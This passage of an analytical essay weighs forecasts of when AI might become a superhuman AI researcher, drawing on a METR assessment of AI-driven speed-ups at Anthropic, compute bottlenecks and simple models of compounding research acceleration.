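Computing power may still matter. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may use little compute to train its final model after running thousands of compute-heavy experiments, which aren't counted in the final training run. The claim that methods dominate therefore depends on counting only training compute. If companies with equally good researchers and models but far fewer GPUs fell steadily behind, much of what looks like algorithmic progress would turn out to depend on computing power for experiments.

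### Forecasts before and after the assessment

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published forecasts from a mathematical model of how automation feeds back into AI progress. The forecasts concern when AI will become a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose assumptions favoured the fastest progress, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. Even in his version of the model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026 was below 4%.

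After the METR assessment, all of the update's authors forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland and colleagues reached their dates in several ways:

| Method | What has to hold | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
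| Extend the recent growth of research judgement in a straight line | The recent pace continues without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | The reports are accurate and grow exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | The trend continues to the hardest tasks | Late 2027 |
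| Extend the extra speed-up from each point on the Epoch index | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | METR's estimate and the rest of the model are right | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about its own staff and tasks, so an error in either would move several dates in the same direction.

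The earliest date comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the August model. When a measurement and a model disagree this strongly, either may be wrong. Someone who trusted the August model would conclude that METR's estimate was probably too high, especially since METR's range includes a total acceleration of 1.3, which implies a factor of only about 1.2 from AI. The more cautious forecasters had expected about that much. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model, but they describe their analysis of what went wrong as highly preliminary. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

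The straight-line forecast is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on feedback. It does assume that research judgement will improve along with benchmark scores, but the agents in the CRUX study wrote working code and still drew poor conclusions from it. If agents kept failing at open questions through the first half of 2027 while their benchmark scores continued to rise, that would be evidence against the assumption. The median date of February 2027 can be checked even sooner.

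### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson with a similar result, but that result holds only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more hardware, which is the argument's main assumption.

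Suppose each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the amount of research work that AI can do. With a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, Cotra's square root makes discovery 1.41 times as fast. But each doubling is also harder than the last. If it requires 1.2 times as many discoveries, it takes 85% as long (1.2/1.41), and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into less than seven times the duration of the first. If it requires 1.6 times as many, it takes 13% longer and the acceleration fades. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from METR's assessment which case is closer to the truth, because the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks are redacted.

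The square root may also be too generous. It lets researchers replace computing power with more work indefinitely, so a hundred times as much work makes discovery ten times as fast. If it is harder to substitute one for the other, the rate might instead be

1 / (½/L + ½/K),

where L is research work and K is computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. Ten times as much work then makes discovery 1.8 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it 1.98 times as fast, and no amount can more than double it while K stays at 1. METR's result counts somewhat against a ceiling this low, since doubling overall progress through methods alone requires more than a doubling of discovery. But computing power has not stayed fixed, and agents can also raise the ceiling by making experiments cheaper, for example with faster GPU kernels.

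METR found no bottleneck that was clearly holding Anthropic back. This is important evidence because many earlier doubts about runaway progress assumed that a shortage of computing power would limit it early. The finding is still compatible with Kaplan's description of computing power as the most important resource. If a company's researchers had too little time to use all their GPUs, the company would not notice a shortage until AI gave them more experiments than the GPUs could run. Growing queues for GPUs, with progress levelling off even as agents became faster, would suggest that it had reached that point.

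Some of the recent gains may be hard to repeat. dprkay notes that AI usage per researcher at OpenAI seems to have doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, reaching $7,500 a day for researchers at the 90th percentile. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that price, it cannot double many more times before it becomes unaffordable. The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning may also be too high already to double again. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from earlier in 2026, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. It also points out that progress on the Epoch index had roughly doubled once before, in early 2024, when coding agents could contribute little to research, so a doubling can happen without AI speeding up its own development. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by October 2026, perhaps because AI's contribution to research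 offset it.

METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". While people choose the research directions, AI can shorten the time between a decision and its result, but people still need time to think and argue about what to do next. For AI to speed up its own development much further, agents would have to make some of those decisions well.

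Future AECI scores will give a rough indication of how much AI is speeding up research. If the change since October 2025 was mainly a one-off, growth in Anthropic's scores should slow towards 15 points a year. If AI provides a steady boost, growth should stay at about 29 points a year, and if the gains compound, it should be faster still. A small change in the growth rate would not be conclusive, because METR's estimate varied so much with the assumed difficulty of tasks. There would be more convincing evidence that agents can supply ideas as well as code if a model developed a training method as good as SDPO without having seen it, which neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 managed.
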